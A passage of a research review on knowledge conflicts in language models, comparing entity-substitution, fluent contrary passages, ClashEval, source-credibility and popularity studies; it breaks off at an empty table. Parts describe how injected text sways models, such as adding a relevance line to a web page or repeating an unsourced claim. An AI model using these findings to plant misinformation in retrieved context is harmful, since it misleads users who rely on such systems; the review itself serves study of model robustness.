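Jeripity Venkata argues that a passage with one entity replaced still fits the original answer, and that models can use this as a sign that the substitute is implausible. If so, a model that gives the original answer may be responding sensibly to poor evidence. It may also be repeating what it memorized, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

Replacing every mention of an entity can make a passage less plausible. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) produced the 99,094 training and test items in *Faithfulness-QA* this way. In one item, "Amritsar" replaces "Chicago", so the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois" and the passage mentions the Amritsar White Sox.

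All 200 items in a sample passed their automatic checks, but the checks covered only whether the new name was present, the old name was absent, the text had changed and its length was reasonable. The sample also came from only one of their two source datasets. One of the examples they print from the other dataset is a question about the currency of the Maldives. The answer is supposed to be Sri Lanka, but the altered text as printed still names the Maldives.

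Stricter filters exclude many questions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) kept only 202 of 500 Natural Questions items after quality control for a clean swap, and an audit rated 87% of 200 accepted swaps fluent or borderline. Chen and colleagues dropped 70–80% of their Natural Questions items by keeping only those that the reader model answered correctly and whose answer was an entity. These results therefore apply to a fairly narrow set of short factual questions.

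There is some evidence that incoherence affects the answers. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise when a set of passages contained conflicting answers, so that the system could decline to choose. After training on substituted passages, the classifier was right on 98.6% of the test items made by substitution but on only 13.6% of those built from ambiguous questions, where both answers came with genuine text. This suggests that it had learned to spot signs of the editing, which genuine disagreements don't contain, and a reader model might pick up the same signs.

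But making the substitutes more sensible changed little. A name chosen at random within a type can be absurd, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" for the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving, so the researchers also tried valid answers to a different reading of the same question. With half the passages altered, the reader still gave the original 51% of the time and the substitute 28%, almost the same as with random names. Odd substitutes were apparently not the main problem. The surrounding sentences still described the original answer, and this test could not rule them out as a cause.

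A passage can also be internally consistent and still conflict with what a model has learned about the names in it. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the entities in documents with invented ones, kept each document consistent with the rules of its template, and tested models on reasoning tasks about the documents. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell as the share approached 50% and partly recovered when every entity was invented. Half-altered documents, like passages with one entity replaced, combine familiar names with unfamiliar claims about them.

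Models accept a new answer far more often when the whole passage is written fluently around it, as experiments from 2023 onward show. A bare sentence also avoids inconsistency, because it has no surrounding text to clash with. Jeripity Venkata put a one-sentence contrary claim before each question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. His questions and models differ from those in the T5 experiments, so coherence may explain only part of the gap.

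### Following the passage without understanding it

An answer that gives the substituted name can also be misleading, because the model might have understood the altered sentence or might have picked the nearest name of the right type.

Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the verb in a passage and keeping the answer in place. One question was when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and according to the passage, the 1995 Bills won it. They replaced "won" with "did not win", "might win", "will win" or "lost", none of which supports the answer 1995.

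When Fusion-in-Decoder was given a single passage with every relevant sentence negated, it still gave the original answer 75% of the time. When those sentences used "might" or "will" instead, it did so about 90% of the time. If the year in the same passage had been changed from 1995 to 1936, the model would have passed a substitution test by answering "1936", even though its answer evidently depended little on whether the sentence presented the year as fact.

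Entity substitution is therefore a good way to measure where an answer comes from, and it is cheap. Ju and colleagues made their dataset in about five and a half hours on an ordinary processor, without paying anyone to write text. But substitution is a weak test of whether a model has understood a passage, and an even weaker test of whether it has weighed the evidence.

### Readers that had already seen the questions

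The early results also depend on an unusual kind of training. Longpre and colleagues and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their readers on thousands of questions from the same datasets they used for testing, and memorization ratios were highest for questions that were in the training set or whose answers had appeared there. A reader trained to answer "Germany" to the question about the First World War differs from a chat model that learned the fact from history books.

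Lee and colleagues applied the design to six Qwen3, Llama and Mistral chat models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which they had not fine-tuned on the questions. The models scored 76.0 on average with the original Natural Questions passages and 56.9 with the altered ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the expected answer. With the altered passages, about 70% of the models' first answers appeared word for word in the passage, compared with 82–86% on ordinary sets of questions.

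So the difficulty is not limited to fine-tuned readers. However, the 19-point drop in word overlap does not measure how often the models reverted to the stored answer, because invented answers and badly chosen phrases also lower the overlap. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, since Natural Questions has been public since 2019. They have at most 14 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading assistants of 2026.

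## Experiments with fluent passages written to contradict the model

A model may ignore a swapped name because the rest of the passage still contains clues to the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, removed most such clues by having ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support the contrary answer. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Developers have long since replaced all eight, so the paper's percentages are only of historical interest.

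Coherence and plausibility are easy to confuse in these experiments. A passage is coherent if its sentences connect logically and support its claim. The claim is plausible if it fits what the reader already knows. Either can occur without the other, as in a well-written page claiming that snow is black or a garbled page containing a believable date.

### How Xie and colleagues built the conflicts

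The questions came from two collections. PopQA has about 14,000 questions about single facts, such as who produced a film, and records how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. StrategyQA has 2,290 true–false questions that require several steps, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar.

First, the tested model answered each question without any passage and wrote a paragraph of background to support its answer. The researchers dropped the questions it declined to answer. For each remaining question, they chose a contrary answer and told ChatGPT to write a short, realistic passage supporting it, allowing it to invent the evidence.

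The researchers then used a separate program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to confirm that each passage supported its answer. The program was right on 99% of 200 examples that they checked by hand. They also showed the tested model its own background paragraph and asked the question again. If the model changed its answer, they dropped the item, since the model had evidently not learned the answer very firmly. On PopQA, the largest Llama 2 model changed its answer in 2.3% of cases and Vicuna-33B in 16.6%.

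These steps left 7,947 PopQA items for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. In the conflict test, the model had to choose among the stored answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". This format avoids the problem of scoring correct answers that use unexpected wording.

Some of the contrary passages were true, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly and used the correct answer as the contrary one. ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, so the contrary passage named the real producer, Otto Preminger. When ChatGPT correctly answered that Paris was the capital of the Kingdom of France, the contrary passage claimed it was Néma, a town in Mauritania. The smallest Llama 2 model got 75.9% of the PopQA questions wrong, so before the checks most of its contrary passages must have supported the correct answer. A high acceptance rate for that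 model would partly reflect corrected mistakes.

### What changed when the passage was fluent

Xie and colleagues first repeated the older test with substituted entities. The models often kept their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. In one altered passage, London was the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C.

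When the researchers supplied only the newly written contrary passage, the models usually gave its answer, even though the prompt said they could also use their own knowledge. They also assigned that answer a high probability. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the probability was at least 95% in 91.3% of 1,000 sampled cases in which the model gave the contrary answer.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. Coherence is probably part of the explanation, but their comparison changed several things at once. The passage about Néma states its claim outright, cites an official government website and mentions a royal palace, while the passage about London mentions the capital only in passing. To isolate coherence, an experimenter would have to keep the claim, the length and the amount of supporting detail the same, and vary only whether the sentences fit together.

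Models resisted some claims even when the passages were fluent. The researchers read 50 such cases and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, common sense or questions that gave the answer away. One passage stated that snow is black, and another quoted an invented newspaper report to show that EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event. In these two cases, the plausibility of the claim seems to have mattered more than the quality of the prose, though the snow passage also contradicted itself by mentioning the snow's "white appearance". Since the sample contained only cases of resistance, we can't tell how many equally absurd claims the models accepted.

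What newer models have learned still influences them even when a document is fully consistent. *MemoReason* tested nine models on documents with invented entities. All nine reasoned significantly worse than on the original documents when the change of entities also changed the correct answer, but only three did when the correct answer stayed the same.

### When the prompt supports both answers

Next, Xie and colleagues showed each model both its own background paragraph and the contrary one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave their stored answers much more often than with the contrary passage alone. The effect was stronger for popular subjects, and GPT-4's memorization ratio reached 80% for the most popular ones. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the psychologists' term for favoring evidence that agrees with existing beliefs.

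The label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. Adding the supporting passage made ChatGPT give its stored answer more often, but across all of PopQA it still gave the contrary answer 56.7% of the time and its stored answer 42.7%, a memorization ratio of 0.43.

The order of the passages also mattered. This test used only ChatGPT.

| Passage shown first | PopQA: stored answer | PopQA: contrary answer | StrategyQA: stored answer | StrategyQA: contrary answer |
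|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the stored answer | 46.3% | 52.9% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Random order | 42.7% | 56.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| Supports the contrary answer | 40.0% | 59.7% | 29.9% | 41.0% |

Moving the contrary passage to the front, without changing the evidence itself, increased how often the model followed it by about 7 percentage points on PopQA and 16 on StrategyQA, where ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" about a third of the time.

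In another test, the researchers cut one of the two PopQA passages down to its bare answer. The contrary side won only 18.8% of the time when its passage was cut, down from 56.7%. Cutting the stored side's passage barely changed how often that side won (43.9% instead of 42.7%). So only the contrary answer depended on its supporting detail, at least when the two competed. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always accepted one-sentence claims, but those prompts included no passage for the other side.

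The researchers also varied the number of passages, using up to two for each answer, and added human-written text from Wikipedia. Models generally gave the answer that more passages supported. GPT-4 was the least likely to do so, and often kept its stored answer even when two passages opposed it and only one supported it. With two passages on each side, the smallest Llama 2 model gave its stored answer about 65% of the time.

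The way the evidence was presented also mattered. When the researchers split the StrategyQA passage that ChatGPT had relied on into separate facts, it switched to the opposing passage, which was still intact, in 38.2% of cases. When they added irrelevant passages, ChatGPT ignored them fairly well if there were only a few, but less well as the number grew.

### Why receptive and stubborn behavior are compatible

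The same model accepts a contrary passage shown alone but keeps its stored answer when it also sees a passage that supports that answer, as the odds account predicts. Suppose the prior odds are 4:1 in favor of the stored answer, and each passage has a likelihood ratio of 20. The contrary passage alone changes the odds to 4:20, which leaves the stored answer with a probability of 17%. Adding an equally strong passage for the stored answer restores the odds to 4:1, or 80%, because the model gives both passages equal weight and they cancel out.

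An unbiased model could also prefer the stored answer more strongly for popular subjects, because popularity raises the prior odds that the answer is correct. So neither the return to the stored answer nor the effect of popularity shows that a model is biased.

The test with bare answers is better evidence of bias. A passage full of supporting detail should count for more than a bare name, whether it supports or contradicts the model's stored answer, but for ChatGPT it did so only when it contradicted that answer. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model needs no supporting detail for its stored answer because it has already learned that detail. That may well be true, but an ideal reader would have already included the detail in the prior odds and should not count it again when the name is mentioned. The effects of order and of splitting a passage don't fit the odds account at all.

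GPT-4 may also have favored the passages supporting its answers partly because they were better written or closer to its own style. It had written them itself, while ChatGPT, a weaker model, had written the contrary ones. ChatGPT showed a weaker preference in its own test, where it had written both the supporting and the contrary passages. The test with Wikipedia text makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the contrary passages still came largely from ChatGPT.

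### Passages that may suit a machine reader

The same problem affects the main result, since text from one language model may be unusually persuasive to another. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which models preferred information that a language model had generated. Xie and colleagues compared contrary passages by ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,000 items and found them equally persuasive. Both sets of passages were machine-written, so the comparison can't show how persuasive human-written ones would have been.

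The experiment is realistic for misinformation, because anyone planting it today can have a language model write it. It is a poorer guide to how models treat a correction in a newspaper or a change on a government website.

### Errors of different sizes

For *ClashEval*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Wu, Wu and Zou took existing documents and varied how far the stated answer was from the truth. They had GPT-4o write more than 1,200 questions in six domains: drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. The drug questions came from a reference site for doctors, and the news questions from Associated Press articles of March 2024.

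For dosages, records and news, the researchers multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. The men's Olympic record for 100 metres, 9.63 seconds, could become 11.6 or 0.96 seconds. They shifted dates by up to 100 years in steps of 20. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

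Xie and colleagues mainly varied how well the passage supported its claim. Wu and colleagues kept most of the passage unchanged and varied how believable the claim was, so their experiment mostly tests plausibility. The two factors aren't fully separated, because a sprint time of 0.96 seconds will also clash with any other times in the passage.

All six models adopted the passage's answer less often as that answer moved further from the truth. Claude 3 Opus resisted best, following wrong passages 30% less often than GPT-4o at the same level of distortion. It is sensible for models to resist larger distortions more, but this means they are most likely to adopt believable errors. A doubled drug dose, for example, is a fairly small distortion on a scale that runs to ten times the correct value, but it could still harm a patient.

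Wu and colleagues also used the probabilities of the words in each answer to measure how confident GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were before seeing a passage. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the models followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the domain. The direction is consistent with the odds account, but the effect is modest. Even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate of following the passage by only 45 points.

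### True passages that correct a wrong model

If every passage in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. ClashEval therefore also includes cases where the model's own answer is wrong and the passage is right. The table gives results for both kinds.

| Model | Follows a false passage when its own answer is right | Follows a true passage when its own answer is wrong |
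|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

These models were good at accepting corrections. When only the passage was right, they insisted on their own wrong answer in just 4–7% of cases. Their main weakness was that they also accepted many false passages. (Wu and colleagues additionally report these error rates as shares of both kinds of case together, which halves them. Claude Opus's 31.3% then appears as 15.7%.)

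The benchmark's accuracy score gives both kinds of case equal weight, so a model that always copied the passage or always kept its stored answer would score 50%. Claude Opus scored 74.3%, GPT-3.5 scored 53.9%, and Llama 3 scored only 50.0%, partly because Llama 3 often gave an answer that matched neither its stored answer nor the passage's.

As a simple remedy, Wu and colleagues compared the probability of the model's answer with and without the passage and kept the more probable answer. Models almost automatically give very high probabilities to answers copied from a passage, so ranking each probability among others of the same kind before comparing them worked better. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept its own wrong answer in about 17% of the cases where the passage was right, up from 4%.

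In a further test, GPT-4o and Claude Opus received four extra documents on similar subjects. Both models followed false passages less often, but their overall accuracy also fell. ClashEval deliberately includes a high proportion of errors, so these figures don't estimate how often an assistant goes wrong in ordinary use. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### What makes a real web page convincing

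Many questions have no single correct answer. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write disputed yes–no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find web pages supporting each answer. They showed a model one extract for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which answer it gave. An extract's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that the extract supported.

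The experiment tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, all now obsolete. The models were told to use only the text provided, so the experiment measures how they weigh passages against each other, as far as an instruction can exclude stored knowledge.

Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. The win rate rose substantially when the researchers added a line at the top of an extract saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. The added line did not make the page more coherent or its claim more plausible, so a website owner could use this method without improving the evidence.

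A model's ratings of how convincing evidence is do not reliably predict which evidence its answers will follow. Wan and colleagues had models rate single extracts from 1 to 5, and the ratings had little to do with which extracts the models' answers agreed with when extracts conflicted.

### Who is making the claim, and how often

Under the odds account, a reader should consider where a claim comes from. There is some evidence that models do this poorly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model's confidence did not properly reflect the unreliability of the evidence it was given, although the evidence still helped it reach correct answers.

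Schuster and colleagues directly tested how sources affect a model's choice between conflicting claims, using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took fictional people, organizations and places from the NeoQA dataset and made versions that differed in one attribute, such as a person's nationality. Each prompt showed two conflicting versions as tables. The researchers measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed when each table came with a source. The tables removed differences in writing style, and both claims were about equally plausible, so neither coherence nor plausibility could determine which answer a model favored.

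All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked first overall. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers also had an advantage. An individual's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's table, although the second copy added no information. Two different users with one table each had about the same effect as one user's table shown twice. But when the two users shared a single table, the models still preferred the government's. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people making the claim, whereas under the odds account they should do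 the opposite.

This also casts some doubt on the earlier finding that models follow the majority of passages. Xie and colleagues added passages that supported the same answer, so some of the effect may have come from that answer appearing more often in the prompt.

Telling the models to judge the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues tried further training on only one model, Gemma 3 4B, and it worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced table by 79.2%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over no source.

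Every person and place was invented, so the models had no stored answers for the tables to contradict. A repeated falsehood might sway a model less if it contradicted a familiar fact. The models also had to answer without first reasoning in writing. A model that can list its sources before answering might detect that two of them are the same.

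## Studies of how well known the fact is

The better a model has learned a fact, the less likely a contradictory prompt should be to override it. To test this, researchers must measure how well the model has learned a fact before they contradict it. The most direct measure is how often the fact occurs in the training text, but many developers keep that text private, and linking names to entities across billions of words takes enormous computing power. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the popularity of the subject, the consistency of the model's answers, its confidence, and how often the fact changes. Different substitutes sometimes lead to different predictions about which facts a prompt will override.

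### Page views and PopQA

Popularity became the usual substitute through PopQA, the question set that Xie and colleagues later used for their fluent passages. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built it from 16 kinds of fact in Wikidata, such as directors, authors and occupations. They used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a sign of how often people discuss the subject on the web, and therefore how often it has probably appeared in a model's training data.

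Ten models answered the questions without being given a passage. They were right more often when the subject was popular, and this link was stronger in larger models. The correlation was about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, that version of GPT-3 was right only 19% of the time, hardly better than the 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters. Among these models, all from 2022 or earlier, greater size mainly helped with famous facts.

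Page views measure how popular a subject is, not how well known a particular fact about it is. A famous film's page may get many views even if few texts mention its screenwriter. The kind of fact also mattered, partly because models can guess some answers. For example, a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and it can simply answer "red" when asked for a color.

These tests show that popularity predicts whether a model has stored a fact. They don't show that a model is more likely to keep its answer about a popular fact when the prompt contradicts it, although Marjanović and colleagues cite them for the claim that popularity makes models use context less. When Mallen and colleagues did add a retrieved passage, the GPT-3 model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of the questions. The passage contained the right answer in only 14% of those cases, compared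 with 42% overall. So a poor passage could mislead the model even when it had stored the answer. Mallen and colleagues then fetched passages only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which raised the best accuracy by 5.3 points to 46.5%. This prevents some conflicts, but it doesn't help when a bad passage is already in the prompt.

### Asking the same question seven ways

Page views are the same for every model, whereas each model has learned different facts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, therefore measured each model's knowledge separately. They had ChatGPT reword each question in seven ways, put all seven versions to the model without a passage, and grouped the answers that agreed. They then calculated what they call memory strength:

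memory strength = Σ (N / 7) × log(N / 7)

where N is the number of answers in a group and the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms, seven matching answers score 0, a split of six to one scores −0.41, and seven different answers score −1.95. The researchers sorted questions into four bands by score. With only seven answers, the top band contains nothing but unanimous answers and the next one nothing but six-to-one splits, so the scale is coarser than the formula suggests.

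In the conflict test, each model read one sentence that contradicted its stored answer, then chose the stored answer, the contrary answer or "Uncertain". All six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, kept their stored answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept its stored answer for 13.3% of the questions in PopQA and 50.0% of those in Natural Questions, which generally cover better-known subjects.

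Claude 3.5 kept its stored answer for only 2.0% of the Natural Questions items, fewer than any other model. But it adopted the contrary answer for only 56.4%, compared with 92.8% for the smallest Llama 2 model, because it chose "Uncertain" for most of the rest. It chose "Uncertain" especially when its memory was strong, which is a reasonable response to a bare sentence that contradicts what it has learned.

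Memory strength was a poor predictor of which models would give their stored answers most often. Llama-3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six but gave its stored answers second most often. Memory strength did not explain differences between kinds of question either. ChatGPT answered more consistently about dates than about people, yet it kept its stored answer less often for dates (9.2% of questions) than for people (24.5%). A model can also be perfectly consistent without knowing the fact, for example if it always guesses "red" when asked an object's color.

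The percentages also depend heavily on the order of the answer options. On PopQA, the smallest Llama 2 model kept its stored answer 0.4% of the time when that option came first and 59.4% of the time when the contrary option came first. In both orders, stored answers were more common when memory was stronger, so this trend is more trustworthy than any single figure.

Even GPT-4 gave up more of its stored answers when the contrary claim was repeated. On Natural Questions, it kept 50.0% of them after reading the claim once, 17.3% after reading the same sentence three times, and 11.3% after reading three differently worded versions. It kept 39.9% after reading three sentences with invented supporting details. Rewording a claim adds no new evidence, so here again repetition sways the model more than it should under the odds account.

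### Confidence and changing facts

Confidence is quicker to measure because it needs only the word probabilities in a single answer. In the ClashEval tests by Wu and colleagues, it predicted resistance to the prompt. Probabilities can also reveal knowledge too weak to appear in an answer. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong answer that the prompt did not mention. Small models that almost never produced a book's author still tended to give the right name the higher probability, although the researchers guarantee only a minimum accuracy of 50% for this test, which is no better than guessing.

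The DynamicQA dataset gave a different result. Marjanović and colleagues took about 5,000 questions from PopQA and used the number of Wikidata edits to each fact as a sign of how often it changes. They labelled facts with no edits static and facts with more than one edit temporal. They added 694 questions on disputed subjects, taken from Wikipedia articles where editors kept reversing each other's changes. Each question appeared twice, once with its original passage and once with a rival answer substituted into that passage. The table shows how often the three small chat models they tested switched to the passage's answer.

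| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

To measure uncertainty, they sampled ten answers without the passage and calculated how much these differed in meaning, much like counting answers across paraphrases. In Llama 2, this measure had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far a passage shifted the model. The correlation was positive in one of the other two models and negative in the other.

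A likely reason for the clash with the consistency and confidence results is that these models had learned few of the facts. Without a passage, they answered only 7–13% of the static and temporal questions correctly. Most items therefore tested whether a passage would change a wrong answer, which may often have been a guess.

The number of edits was a stronger predictor than uncertainty. In Llama 2, its correlation with the size of the shift was −0.27, while the correlation for the subject's popularity had a magnitude of only about 0.10. But the detailed figures only partly support Augenstein's ranking of changeability above popularity. Among temporal questions on which Llama 2 either switched to the passage's answer or stuck to its own, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of edits lowered the chance of switching by about 8 percentage points, and the same increase in the answer's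 popularity lowered it by 5. The corresponding drops were 7 and 6 points for Qwen2, and 5 and 6 for Mistral. All the predictors together explained at most a fifth of the variation.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a changing fact leaves several rival answers in the model, and that a passage has to overcome all of them. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, found signs of such rivals. They asked 12 models about changing facts in cloud-service updates and reports of disease outbreaks, and counted the latest answer available before each model's training cut-off as correct. In 32–45% of cases, a model gave an outdated answer to an open question but picked the correct one from a list, though some of those picks may have been lucky guesses. The tests included no contrary passages, so they don't show whether rival answers make a model harder to correct.

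### One contrary sentence and five newer models

In a preprint of May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of a subject's popularity on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three proprietary ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He chose 450 PopQA questions and divided them equally by the subject's monthly page views into obscure (27 to 373), middle and famous (2,893 to 492,490) groups. He took each contrary answer from another fact of the same kind. For the obscure film *Supercock*, directed by Gus Trikonis, the contradicting sentence named David Nutter as director.

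After asking each question on its own, he introduced the contrary sentence in three ways. In the first, the prompt contained only the sentence and the question. In the second, the prompt began by reminding the model of its earlier answer. In the third, he reconstructed a conversation in which the model had already given that answer, then added a new message with the contrary sentence. The table shows how often each model then gave the contrary answer.

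| Model | Sentence alone: obscure | Sentence alone: famous | Reminder: obscure | Reminder: famous | Conversation: obscure | Conversation: famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
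| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 52.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the sentence, every model except Llama almost always followed it, even for famous subjects. In the conversations, all except Gemini followed it much less often for famous subjects than for obscure ones. (The preprint's discussion gives GPT-5.5's figure for famous facts as 94.6%, but the table shows that this is the figure for obscure ones.) DeepSeek's figures are low partly because 25.5% of its replies in the conversations matched neither answer.

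In a statistical analysis of the conversations, the odds that a language model followed the sentence fell by 31–40% with each 2.7-fold increase in page views, depending on the model. The estimated drop was largest for Gemini but also least certain, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated "neither" as a separate outcome.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that different factors determine a model's answer in different situations, which he calls regimes. The answer depends on the quality of the document when the model is given only a contrary document, on the strength of the model's stored knowledge when its own answer is also an option, and on the instruction when one names the source to use.

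The first two may be less distinct than he suggests, because popularity can have little visible effect on results close to 100%. In the conversations, the odds that Claude followed the sentence were about 20:1 for obscure facts and 2.5:1 for famous ones, an eightfold difference. With the sentence alone, its odds for famous facts were about 75:1. The same eightfold difference would put its odds for obscure facts at 600:1, or 99.8%, which a test of 150 obscure facts can't distinguish from the 100% he observed. Llama's results were further from 100%, and popularity made a difference in all three versions.

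The preprint also doesn't test coherence, the main factor in the first regime, because all the contrary statements were single assertive sentences. Jeripity Venkata infers the importance of coherence by contrasting the experiments of Longpre and colleagues with those of Xie and colleagues, but those experiments also differed in their models and questions. His account of earlier papers needs checking too, since it credits Augenstein with Xie and colleagues' finding about passages shown alone and in pairs.

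### What the earlier answer adds

The conversations differ from the sentence alone in at least three ways. The stored answer appears in the prompt, where the model can copy it. The model may also tend to avoid contradicting its previous reply to the user. Finally, the new message opens with a statement that a new source disagrees, which the other versions lack. Any of these could make the model keep its answer, however well it has learned the fact.

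If the pressure to be consistent with earlier answers is equally strong for every fact, it can't by itself explain why models resisted contradiction more on famous facts. But some earlier answers may have been less firm than others. If a model had replied that it wasn't sure who directed *Supercock*, it had little to be consistent with. A better test would put a false answer in the model's earlier turn. If the model kept to that answer as firmly as to a true one, the resistance would come from the conversation and not from stored knowledge.

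Many of the earlier answers were wrong. Without a contrary sentence, the models answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, and Jeripity Venkata kept the questions they missed. In the reminder version, Llama followed the contrary sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference. At least for Llama, then, popularity may partly reflect whether the model knew the answer, and the main analysis doesn't separate the two.

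### Telling the model which source to use

A second test used 100 of the questions and changed only the instruction. One version told the model to use only the document, which consisted of the contrary sentence. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

Under the first instruction, all five models followed the sentence 100% of the time. Under the second, the rate was 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. So Gemini can ignore a contrary sentence, though it rarely did so in the conversations. Popularity still made a difference under the second instruction, with Llama following the sentence for 55.9% of obscure facts and 27.3% of famous ones.

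These overall rates evidently leave out replies that matched neither answer. The preprint's breakdown by popularity implies that, when told to use its own knowledge, Claude gave the contrary answer to 5 of the 100 questions, its stored answer to 61, and neither to 34. For Gemini, the corresponding counts are 6, 45 and 49. The preprint nevertheless reports that Claude gave its stored answer 92.4% of the time. The "neither" replies might be admissions of ignorance, new guesses, or short surnames that the automatic scoring missed. The instruction clearly stops these models from copying the sentence, but they give their stored answers less often than the overall rates suggest.

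### Popularity or stability?

Jeripity Venkata also compared popularity with the number of Wikidata edits. The two were uncorrelated in his sample (−0.002), and when he analysed the conversations using both, only popularity predicted resistance. In DynamicQA, edits had looked at least as important as popularity. He proposes that the results differ because DynamicQA includes facts that change, such as who is prime minister, whereas his questions mostly concern films and books, whose directors and authors don't change. The number of edits to a film's entry may therefore reflect only how active volunteers have been.

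However, Marjanović and colleagues drew both their static and temporal questions from PopQA, the collection he also used, and their regression covered only the temporal ones. The contrast between changing facts in one dataset and stable facts in the other is therefore much weaker than his explanation requires. Many of their "temporal" facts may also be stable facts that somebody corrected or completed.

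The way edits were counted may matter more. Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the fact itself, such as a film's director. Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's entire entry, so a change to Rand Paul's office or date of birth would count towards a question about his father. He acknowledges that this may hide an effect. He also chose subjects ranging from very obscure to very famous, while most of the facts in DynamicQA have very low popularity, so popularity is less likely to predict anything there. His models had also learned far more of the answers than the three small ones had.

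His result comes from a single-author study of one dataset, which contains a disproportionate number of questions about directors, genres and screenwriters. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to test the same models on facts that actually change and facts that don't. They would also need to count the edits to each fact separately and keep only questions the models can answer without help.

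## Experiments that vary the instruction and the task

A question placed after a passage is ambiguous, because the person asking may want an answer that is faithful to the passage, as a teacher does in a reading test, or one that is accurate. Many conflict experiments don't tell the model which to give, though the instruction can change the result. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, changing the instruction took GPT-5.5 from always following a sentence that contradicted what it had learned to rarely doing so.

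### Asking for Bob's opinion

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, removed the ambiguity by attributing the passage to a narrator called Bob. In one of their altered passages, someone called Bosco headlines the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. When the prompt just asked who performed, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, gave the real answer, Lady Gaga. It did the same when the question ended "based on the given text". It answered Bosco when the prompt began "Bob said", quoted the passage, and asked who performed the halftime show "in Bob's opinion".

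The researchers tested the model on Natural Questions passages with one entity replaced, and kept only questions that it answered correctly without a passage. Some prompts included up to 16 worked examples, with either original or altered passages. The table shows the memorization ratio for text-davinci-003.

| Prompt | No examples | Examples with original passages | Examples with altered passages |
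|---|---|---|---|
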